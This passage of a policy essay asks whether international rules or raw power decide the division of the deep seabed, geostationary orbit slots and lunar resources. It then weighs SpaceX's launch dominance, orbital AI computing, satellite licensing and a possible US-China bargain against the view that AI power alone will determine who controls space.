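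Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, so it is too early to say who gets the metal. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has clearly changed who holds the right to look for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, the International Seabed Authority has 31 active exploration contracts, 17 of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and the United States can't obtain one because it never joined the convention. Nauru and Tonga, which have no deep-sea mining industry, sponsor two of the contracts.

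Those two contracts also show how a strong party can take over what a rule sets aside for weak ones. Both cover areas that the ISA had reserved with developing countries in mind, and both belong to subsidiaries of The Metals Company. Nauru did gain some leverage from this. It triggered a clause that gave the ISA until July 2023 to finish its mining rules, a deadline the ISA missed. But the islands' position depended on the company having no alternative to the ISA. The company now prefers the American route, and it may have to give up overlapping ISA rights if it gets an American permit.

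The ISA's slowness made leaving more attractive. It had been writing its mining rules for more than a decade, and the company's chief executive accused its members of failing to deliver the clarity they had promised. According to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*, the ISA's council postponed the rules again in July 2026. An American permit might now push the ISA to finish them, for fear that other countries would also act without it. If so, a threat to leave would have changed the rule for a second time, after first doing so in 1994.

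### Slots above the equator

A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears motionless from the ground and a fixed dish can point at it. There is only one such orbit, and if neighbouring satellites on the same frequencies have to stay two degrees apart to avoid interference, it has room for 180 of them.

In 1976 very few countries could launch a satellite into geostationary orbit. That December a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá and claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and so isn't part of outer space, and that anyone putting a satellite there needed their permission. The space powers ignored them. None of the claimants could remove a satellite, and the other countries had nothing to gain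 by agreeing.

Poorer countries did much better at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. The ITU's basic rule is first come, first served. A country files plans for a satellite, and anyone who files later has to avoid interfering with it. Poorer countries feared that the geostationary ring would be full before they could afford a satellite. Conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a compromise that reserved at least one position for every member on certain frequencies and left most of the rest open to whoever filed first.

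Early users still got most of the valuable positions, but the compromise shifted the division slightly toward countries that had no means of taking anything. The space powers could have refused, but they accepted a smaller share. The equatorial countries had asked for a veto over the whole ring, whereas the compromise required only one position for each country. It was also made in a forum where every member has a vote and which the space powers needed for their own satellites.

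Tonga did even better by exploiting the ordinary filing rules. In the late 1980s it applied for 16 orbital positions, far more than a kingdom of about 100,000 people could use, and planned to rent them out. Established satellite operators protested, and Tonga settled for six. An Indonesian company later moved a satellite into a position Tonga had claimed, and the two sides had to negotiate. Tonga had no rockets and almost no navy, so any rent it earned came almost entirely from its rights under the filing rules.

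The ITU has no police and can't fine anyone. Its rules hold mainly because two satellites that broadcast on the same frequency from the same place spoil each other's signals, so even a superpower would rather coordinate. The example applies less well to a Dyson swarm, where collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out but aren't shaded in return. Whoever built closest to the Sun could ignore everybody else, so a rule about sunlight would have to be upheld some other way.

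### Title to the Moon's minerals

Three years after the Bogotá meeting, the UN tried to set rules for the Moon's resources like those it would soon set for the seabed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared these resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its parties to setting up an international system to govern mining once it became feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries that had brought anything back from the Moon, did not sign. American space enthusiasts, who hoped to settle space themselves, lobbied the Senate against it.

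The two agreements shared a principle, but nearly every country joined the seabed treaty while the space powers stayed out of the lunar one. One likely reason is that the Law of the Sea Convention combined its seabed rules with provisions that benefited individual states. It also protects the right of ships to pass through straits and gives coastal states control of resources up to 200 nautical miles out. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when it was considering the convention, said that even its American critics seemed to accept that the navigation rules benefit the United States (*Kerry Statement at 3rd Law of the Sea Hearing*, 2012). The Moon Agreement called for strong states to share and gave them little in return. A rule on sharing sunlight would probably have a better chance in a treaty that also gave the leading AI powers something they wanted soon, such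 as protection for their satellites.

The United States passed its own space resources law in 2015, which Luxembourg and others have imitated. Like the seabed law of 1980, it disclaims sovereignty over the place where the mining happens. In 2020 NASA offered four companies small sums, just one dollar in one case, for lunar soil that they would collect and hand over on the Moon. It did so to establish that such a sale was legal. The strongest space power evidently thought a precedent worth having, but the sums were too small to show that it would pay much for one.

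Derrig and Hassanali's explanation of the seabed licences suggests that American title to lunar ice is more secure than American title to seabed nickel. The value of a national licence is roughly proportional to the number of important countries that respect it. On the seabed, America's old partners have all moved to the ISA. In space, no rival system has attracted them, and many have signed the Artemis Accords, which endorse resource extraction.

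So far, countries have taken only samples from the Moon. The Apollo astronauts brought back about 382 kg of rock and soil, and Soviet and Chinese probes a few kilograms more. Every country has treated what it collected as its own, and nobody has seriously objected. The United States formally gave up the chance to claim the Moon itself when it accepted the ban on such claims in 1967, two years before it became the only country able to land people there. In 1969 Congress specified that the flag on the Moon was a gesture of national pride and not a claim. These concessions were easy to make because the United States had no plans to use the territory. It won't be clear whether the ban affects who gets the Moon's ice until somebody badly wants it.

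### When strong states accepted a cost

| Case | Who could take the resource | Rule | Who got it | Did the rule change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordesillas | Spain and Portugal, later France, England and the Netherlands | A line 370 leagues west of Cape Verde | Spain and Portugal at first, later all five | Between the two signatories, for some decades |
| Nuclear monopoly | The United States | The Baruch Plan, which failed | The United States, then the Soviet Union and Britain | No |
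| Deep seabed | The United States and a few industrial countries | ISA control and shared benefits | Nobody yet | For exploration rights; still open for the metal |
| Geostationary orbit | A few launching countries | Claims of sovereignty; then ITU filing rules and reserved positions | Mostly early users, with a minimum for everyone | The claims didn't; the ITU's rules did, modestly |
| Space resources | The United States and the Soviet Union, later China | The Moon Agreement; then national laws on title | Nobody, apart from samples | Too early to tell |

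Strong states wrote the Tordesillas treaty, the 1994 revision of the seabed rules, and the 2015 space law. This supports only the mild claim that power shapes rules. Tordesillas is the only one of the three where the choice between two available rules plausibly changed who got a territory as large as a country.

Outright breaches are rarer than one might expect, but they do occur. Congress broke Roosevelt's promise to Churchill without knowing about it, and Spain took the Philippines even though they lay on Portugal's side of the line Spain had agreed to. France, England and the Netherlands ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas but had never agreed to it. The American seabed order is harder to classify, because the United States never ratified the Law of the Sea convention and disputes that its seabed rules bind countries outside it. Strong states seem to prefer declining to join an agreement,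 reinterpreting it or rewriting it to openly breaking it. That leaves their rivals with fewer clear violations to object to, which is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that such a violation would prompt other countries to step in.

The clearest cases of a strong state giving something up are the reserved positions in orbit, Portugal's payment for the Moluccas, and America's thirty years of deference to international rules on the seabed. The space powers gave up little by accepting the reserved positions, and they needed the ITU anyway. Portugal paid to keep the peace with an equal. The United States gave up almost nothing on the seabed until people wanted the metal there, and then it stopped deferring.

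The seabed case therefore counts against rules that take effect only later, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse's limits that would start once the space economy had grown. If a state signs because a rule requires no sacrifice yet, its signature is no evidence that it will comply once the rule does. The Moon Agreement also put off its hard part until mining became feasible, and the space powers still wouldn't sign. Something has to hold the rule in place when it starts to require sacrifice, whether that is a strong rival, a shared interest such as clear radio signals, or a company that needs customers abroad.

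### Why companies wanted legal title

Companies offer a useful test, because one backed by a powerful government could in principle start mining without a legal right to do so. Some companies have long wanted legal justification as well. In 1603 a Dutch captain seized a valuable Portuguese ship near Singapore. The Dutch East India Company, which benefited from the prize, had the lawyer Hugo Grotius write a defence of the seizure. In 1609 he published part of it as *The Free Sea*, which argued that Portugal could not own the ocean. The company had already won the ship by force, but it still had to reassure shareholders and friendly governments.

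The best modern evidence comes from Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. It had been exploring the seabed for more than 40 years, had spent over $500 million and held American licences, according to UNCLOS Debate's *Only U.S. firm with claim rights for deep seabed mining*. The American government maintained that its citizens could mine the deep seabed whether or not it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but Lockheed refused to go ahead on that basis. Its chief executive told a Senate committee in 2012 that investments of billions of dollars needed "clear legal rights" under the treaty. ExxonMobil's chief executive wrote much the same about drilling for oil and gas further offshore.

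These letters deserve some suspicion, because both companies were trying to persuade senators to ratify a treaty and had nothing to lose by asking for extra legal protection. Lockheed's later actions are more convincing. Its British subsidiary obtained an ISA contract in 2013 with Britain as its sponsor, so the company went to some trouble to get the title through Britain that it couldn't get through the United States. Opponents of ratification point out, as UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS* does, that American companies can always use foreign subsidiaries. That is a decent argument that the United States doesn't need to join, but a company would hardly bother with a foreign subsidiary if international title were worthless.

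The Metals Company is the harder case, since it has turned to the United States for a permit. Its annual report of March 2026, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, warns investors that other countries may not recognise an American permit, which could make it harder to ship, process and sell the metal and expose the company to legal action abroad. Companies list even remote risks in such reports, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But the company is also paying to keep its ISA contracts, and has applied to extend one of them, while it pursues the American permit. Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reports that the ISA is investigating contractors that try to bypass it.

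Investors seem less worried than the lawyers. The company's shares rose 13% the morning it announced that an American decision was near. So a permit from one powerful country is worth a good deal, even if less than a legal title that everyone respects. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investors, treats the competing systems as a source of uncertainty, which mostly raises the cost of borrowing.

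An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose a mine costs $2 billion to build and then earns $300 million a year for 20 years. If secure title lets the company raise money at 10% a year, those earnings are worth about $2.55 billion today, so the company builds the mine. If doubtful title raises the rate to 20%, they are worth only about $1.46 billion, and the mine isn't worth building. The rule on title can therefore decide whether the mine gets built even if nobody uses force or goes to court, because lenders charge more when they expect a dispute.

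However, legal title alone does not create an industry. Two American start-ups, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, pushed for the 2015 space law. Within about four years of its passage, both had run short of money and been acquired without mining anything. International Seabed Authority contractors have had internationally recognised exploration rights for over two decades and haven't started commercial mining either. Metal prices and technology explain much of why Lockheed has not used its seabed licences, so America's failure to ratify the Law of the Sea Convention cannot be the only cause.

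Miners need legal title to satisfy lenders, insurers, and customers in countries their own government doesn't control. A company that ships nickel to German carmakers needs Germany to accept that the company owns the nickel. An asteroid miner that sells platinum on Earth would be in the same position. But the largest projects in space might not sell anything to outsiders. If a company's machines built more machines from asteroid rock and collected power for its own data centres, it would need no foreign buyers and, after a while, no loans. It would care most about legal title at the beginning, while it still had to raise money and buy parts on Earth.

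## What AI and launch powers do now

SpaceX is still at that early stage. It hopes to run solar-powered computers in orbit and eventually to build a base on the Moon and cities on other planets. For now it sells shares, borrows heavily and needs government permission for every launch. It launches most of what the world sends to orbit and owns some of the largest AI data centres on Earth, so it is a good company to watch for signs of whether power over AI leads to power in space or the other way round.

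### A rocket company that rents out computers

SpaceX acquired xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in February 2026 and went public in June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (SpaceX, 2026), a filing for the public offering, describes SpaceX as the first company to run a single AI training cluster on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for AI, $5.25 billion for the segment made up mostly of the Starlink satellite internet service, and $1.77 billion for launch. The launch figure is small partly because SpaceX mostly launches its own satellites.

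Much of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from other AI companies. According to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for three years to use a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied about half of SpaceX's AI revenue that quarter. This arrangement makes "control of AI" harder to define than the dependence thesis assumes. Anthropic decides what its models do, but SpaceX owns the building and the chips, and either company could cause problems for the other.

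At SpaceX, money has so far flowed from space to AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink's segment made an operating profit of $1.2 billion, which offset about half of the AI segment's $2.5 billion loss. AI took more than three quarters of the company's capital spending. AI revenue has grown ninefold since then, so the flow may soon reverse, but the spending is growing too. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company expects to invest $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice as much as in the third.

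Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the best AI but no rockets, so the companies that lead in AI are not necessarily the ones that dominate launch. This is some evidence against a tight link between the two kinds of power. But the thesis is about what happens once someone has transformative AI, and nobody has it yet.

### How concentrated launch is

SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, or 81% of the world total, while everyone else carried 537 tonnes, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026). It also launched nearly twice as many rockets as China that year, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). From January to mid-November 2026, SpaceX carried another 1,683 tonnes. Kadoa's percentages for Starlink imply that this was about 77% of the world total, though many of the 2026 masses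 are early estimates.

These figures measure what companies launched rather than their full launch capacity. Starlink satellites made up 84% of SpaceX's mass in 2025. Excluding them, SpaceX carried about 373 of the remaining 909 tonnes, or 41%. SpaceX leads partly because it launches so many of its own satellites.

Parrack's estimate that the United States could have around 99% of launch capacity, which he discussed on a podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, is for a world where Starship is in regular use. Starship is much larger than SpaceX's current Falcon rockets, and the company designed it to be fully reusable. It had made 15 flights by mid-November. Some simple arithmetic shows how often it would have to fly. Suppose each flight carries 150 tonnes and SpaceX's Falcon rockets keep carrying what they did in 2025:

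| Starship flights | Everyone else's payload per year | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 537 tonnes | 81% |
| One a week | 537 tonnes | 95% |
| One a day | 537 tonnes | 99% |
| One a day | 5,370 tonnes | 91% |

So 99% is plausible if Starship flies daily and no one else expands. The American share would be slightly higher, because a few of the other rockets are American. The last row matters more, because China is making progress. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders*, the notice for a think-tank discussion, mentions China's recent milestones in recovering boosters, the step that made SpaceX's rockets cheap. SpaceX would keep more than 90% even if everyone else grew tenfold, but a rival with 9% can build a good deal in space.

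Canales (2026) argues in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* that launch capacity, rather than money or radio spectrum, now limits every satellite constellation. This fits the sceptical view of space rules fairly well, since a legal right to an orbit is of little use without a rocket to get there.

SpaceX's share is also not simply America's, because Elon Musk controls the company through special shares. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* warns that the government loses bargaining power when it depends so heavily on one supplier. For now, SpaceX also depends on the US government, which provides about a fifth of its revenue. But SpaceX has told investors that it might put its own orbital computing ahead of new government work, even though this could harm its relationship with regulators.

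### When launch adds to AI power

According to the dependence thesis, AI will determine how space is divided. If computing moves into orbit, the division of space will also affect AI. Satellites in certain orbits get nearly constant sunlight, so they could power AI without competing for electricity on the ground. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI computing satellites as early as 2028 and talks of eventually having millions. Launch is the main obstacle. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that the company lists Starship delays first among its risks and that its plans for orbital computing depend on the rocket.

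If each tonne of satellite supports 100 kilowatts of computing, a gigawatt of computing in orbit would weigh 10,000 tonnes. That is over four times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025, and launching it would take about 67 Starship flights. The launches would cost $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $1 billion at $100 per kilogram. All other launch providers together lift 537 tonnes a year, enough to add about 54 megawatts if they carried nothing else. A rival that relied on them could have excellent chips and models and still be unable to compete in orbital computing.

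Orbital computing could widen an existing American lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries' combined computing power in orbit matched their combined total on the ground, and the United States had 99% of the orbital part, its overall lead would nearly double to about 17 to 1, even without better algorithms.

In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a Forethought study, Parrack and Moorhouse think orbital data centres are unlikely to reach meaningful scale before 2030. In a podcast on the subject, Forethought says the case for them depends on Starship bringing launch costs down toward $100 per kilogram or below. One listener objected that even the study's slow scenario had three Starship flights a day in 2031. The listener gave less than a 5% chance to either $100 per kilogram or daily flights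 by 2032. If transformative AI arrives before orbital data centres reach meaningful scale, it will have been built almost entirely on the ground. The later it arrives, the more time launch and orbital slots will have had to affect who leads in AI.

All of this is consistent with the dependence thesis, which excludes effects that operate through AI power itself. But it counts against the advice to ignore space and work only on AI. If computing moves to orbit, the agency that licenses satellites will also be regulating AI, even if it doesn't intend to.

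### A bargain between the United States and China

Parrack's podcast with Davidson also covers why American launch dominance could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race happens. The simplest reason is that it changes what each side could expect without a deal. In the earlier bargaining model, a war would destroy a tenth of the resources. If dominance in orbit raised America's chance of winning from 70% to 80%, China's possible share in a peaceful deal would fall from 27–37% to 18–28%.

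Launch capacity also gives the United States something to trade. It could offer China guaranteed room on its rockets, a share of the best orbits or a limit on interceptors that could block Chinese launches, in return for limits on Chinese AI or inspections of Chinese data centres. These concessions might help China a lot without hurting America much. America's bargaining position would weaken as Chinese rockets improved, so America has some reason to make the offer early.

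China would have good reason to distrust a promise of room on American rockets. It would probably prefer something harder to take back, such as help filling its own orbits with satellites before it accepted any limits on AI.

An AI agreement might have to cover space anyway. Several leaders of AI companies, including Musk, have called for slowing down frontier AI, and Parrack argues that America could do so without losing its real advantage, its stock of computing power. But if the two countries agreed to cap computing and counted only chips on the ground, chips in orbit would escape the cap, which would mainly benefit the country with the rockets. To prevent this, they would need to count chips on satellites too, and probably inspect payloads before launch. Those would be space rules, and their terms could affect which country gets the best orbits even if the agreement had frozen both countries'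 AI power.

### Fighting over filings

Powerful actors put a lot of effort into space rules. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Amazon, which is building a rival to SpaceX's Starlink, urged the FCC to refuse. A few weeks before SpaceX applied, a Chinese institute had filed plans at the International Telecommunication Union for two constellations totalling about 193,000 satellites.

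Neither filing is a good forecast of what will be launched. If each satellite weighed just one tonne, the Chinese constellations would weigh 86 times as much as everything China has ever put into orbit, and SpaceX's would weigh about 110 times as much as everything SpaceX has launched into orbit. But an early filing can give an operator priority over later ones, and filing costs far less than launching. The rules limit such claims by requiring operators to launch their satellites in stages. Under ITU rules, an operator has seven years to start using its frequencies. It must then have 10% of the constellation in orbit within two years of the end of that period, and all of it within seven years of the end of that period.

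Deadlines like these can favour companies that own rockets. Amazon's American licence required it to have half of its 3,236 satellites in orbit by July 2026. In January it asked for two more years, partly because it couldn't get enough launches. So a rule meant to stop companies from hoarding orbits could take them from a company without rockets and leave them for its competitor.

Objections sometimes change what a company is allowed to do. When SpaceX wanted to move thousands of planned satellites to lower orbits in 2021, Amazon complained that the satellites would come too close to its own. The FCC approved the move but made SpaceX keep them below 580 km. In 2022 the FCC allowed only 7,500 of the roughly 30,000 satellites that SpaceX had requested for its next generation, after NASA and others raised concerns about collisions. It approved another 7,500 in January 2026. These limits may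 not have held SpaceX back much, because it didn't have the rockets to launch 30,000 satellites.

A purchase is better evidence than a filing. Gerut reports that SpaceX agreed in October to buy a set of American radio licences, reportedly for $8 billion, about twice what its launch segment earned in all of 2025. The purchase includes no hardware, only permission to use certain frequencies, and it needs the FCC's approval. Still, a radio licence is an unusually strong right, and nobody would pay $8 billion today for a licence to mine an asteroid. The American government enforces radio licences on American territory, and a company that ignored them would suffer interference too.

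SpaceX's 2020 terms of service for Starlink asked customers to accept that no government on Earth has authority over activities on Mars. That clause can't release the United States from its responsibility for American companies under the Outer Space Treaty, but it may suggest what SpaceX would prefer if it had the choice.

Governments behave in much the same way. In April 2020 President Trump signed an order rejecting the view of space as a global commons and telling officials to oppose attempts to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites, and argued that Article VI made the United States responsible. China and Russia have long proposed a treaty that would ban weapons in orbit, which American missile defence would need, but not the development of ground-based missiles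 like the one China used to destroy a satellite in 2007. In 2022 the United States promoted a ban on destructive tests of that kind of missile. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia against.

So each side likes rules that mostly constrain the other. This supports the mild claim that power shapes rules, but countries would hardly bother with rules they thought had no effect. *Securing Cislunar Space and the First Island Off the Coast of Earth* (2024), from the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air and space power, warns that China could set precedents between the Earth and the Moon that would last for decades. The institute wants more American military effort in space, so it has a reason to play up the danger. It also seems to assume that whoever is present will set the precedents, which is closer to the sceptics' view than to faith in treaties.

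### Licences as a lever

Moorhouse has said some policy tools don't depend on international treaties, and licensing is the clearest example. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already requires each state to authorise and supervise its companies in space. A government can change its licence conditions without asking any other country, and its courts and police can enforce them. It could require operators to limit their share of a useful orbit, accept inspections or sell launches to competitors on equal terms.

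In the United States this power is split among agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and can refuse a payload that would harm national security or breach the country's international obligations. The Federal Communications Commission licenses radio frequencies, and has used those licences to make operators bring down satellites in low orbit within five years of the end of their missions. No agency has clear authority over newer activities, such as mining the Moon. In August 2025 President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising them. The order is meant to make approvals quick, but a different president could use the same process to impose conditions.

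Congress could settle the matter by law, which could also bind later presidents. Unless Congress acts, a few FCC commissioners can change the conditions for a million satellites by majority vote, while the UN committee needs consensus among more than a hundred countries. Because so few people decide, the commission's decisions are easy to reverse, and the commission is easy for a large company to lobby.

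Other governments have some influence because they control their own markets. Starlink operates in 164 countries, territories and other markets, and needs permission to transmit in each. The European Commission proposed a space law in June 2025 that would also apply to foreign operators selling services in the European Union. Control over market access gives the EU influence over a company that needs European customers, but it would give little over one whose satellites mainly trained AI for use in the United States.

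AI agreements have so far not covered outer space. SpaceX joined the voluntary accord that the White House announced in September 2026, but the accord's commitments with deadlines concern safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China signed, discusses the risks of advanced AI without mentioning outer space. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, they didn't extend this to weapons in orbit.

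Any rule that starts later also needs to define clearly when it starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested limits that would take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Forethought cites a figure of about 0.6% already, nearly all of it from services such as communications and navigation. Satellite internet and orbital data centres could push the space economy past 1% long before anyone mined an asteroid. That might make the trigger more useful than MacAskill and Moorhouse intended, or it might just lead governments to redefine the space economy.

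### How far today's conduct predicts

A sceptic could reply that all this only shows how companies and states behave while they still need each other. SpaceX files forms because the FCC could shut down its American business. The company also needs investors, foreign customers and a government that buys its rockets. A company or state with a long lead in AI might not need any of these.

This objection is strong, because obeying a rule when breaking it would bring heavy penalties says very little about whether a leader is committed to it. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be committed to the rules or opportunistic. A committed leader has a 99% chance of complying today and an opportunist 95%, since both can see the penalties. If the leader complies, the probability that it is committed rises only from 50% to 51%. If it breaks a rule, the probability falls to 17%. Compliance now is therefore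 weak evidence for the independent-lever view, but a violation would be fairly strong evidence against it.

The American permits for seabed mining show a strong state working outside an international system that had become inconvenient. Project Ploughshares describes American plans to be "combat-ready" in space, French plans for satellites armed with lasers, and many other states' pursuit of weapons that could disable satellites. Most of this breaks no treaty, but it suggests that governments aren't counting on rules to protect them.

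SpaceX's lead in launch is a partial answer to the sceptic. SpaceX launches about four fifths of the world's payload, yet it still asks permission, accepts limits on its orbits and pays billions for licences. A huge lead in one kind of power evidently doesn't free an actor from rules while others hold different kinds. The comparison fails if AI gives one actor an advantage in every kind of power at once. It is also weaker for a state such as the United States, which needs no one's licence, than for a company.
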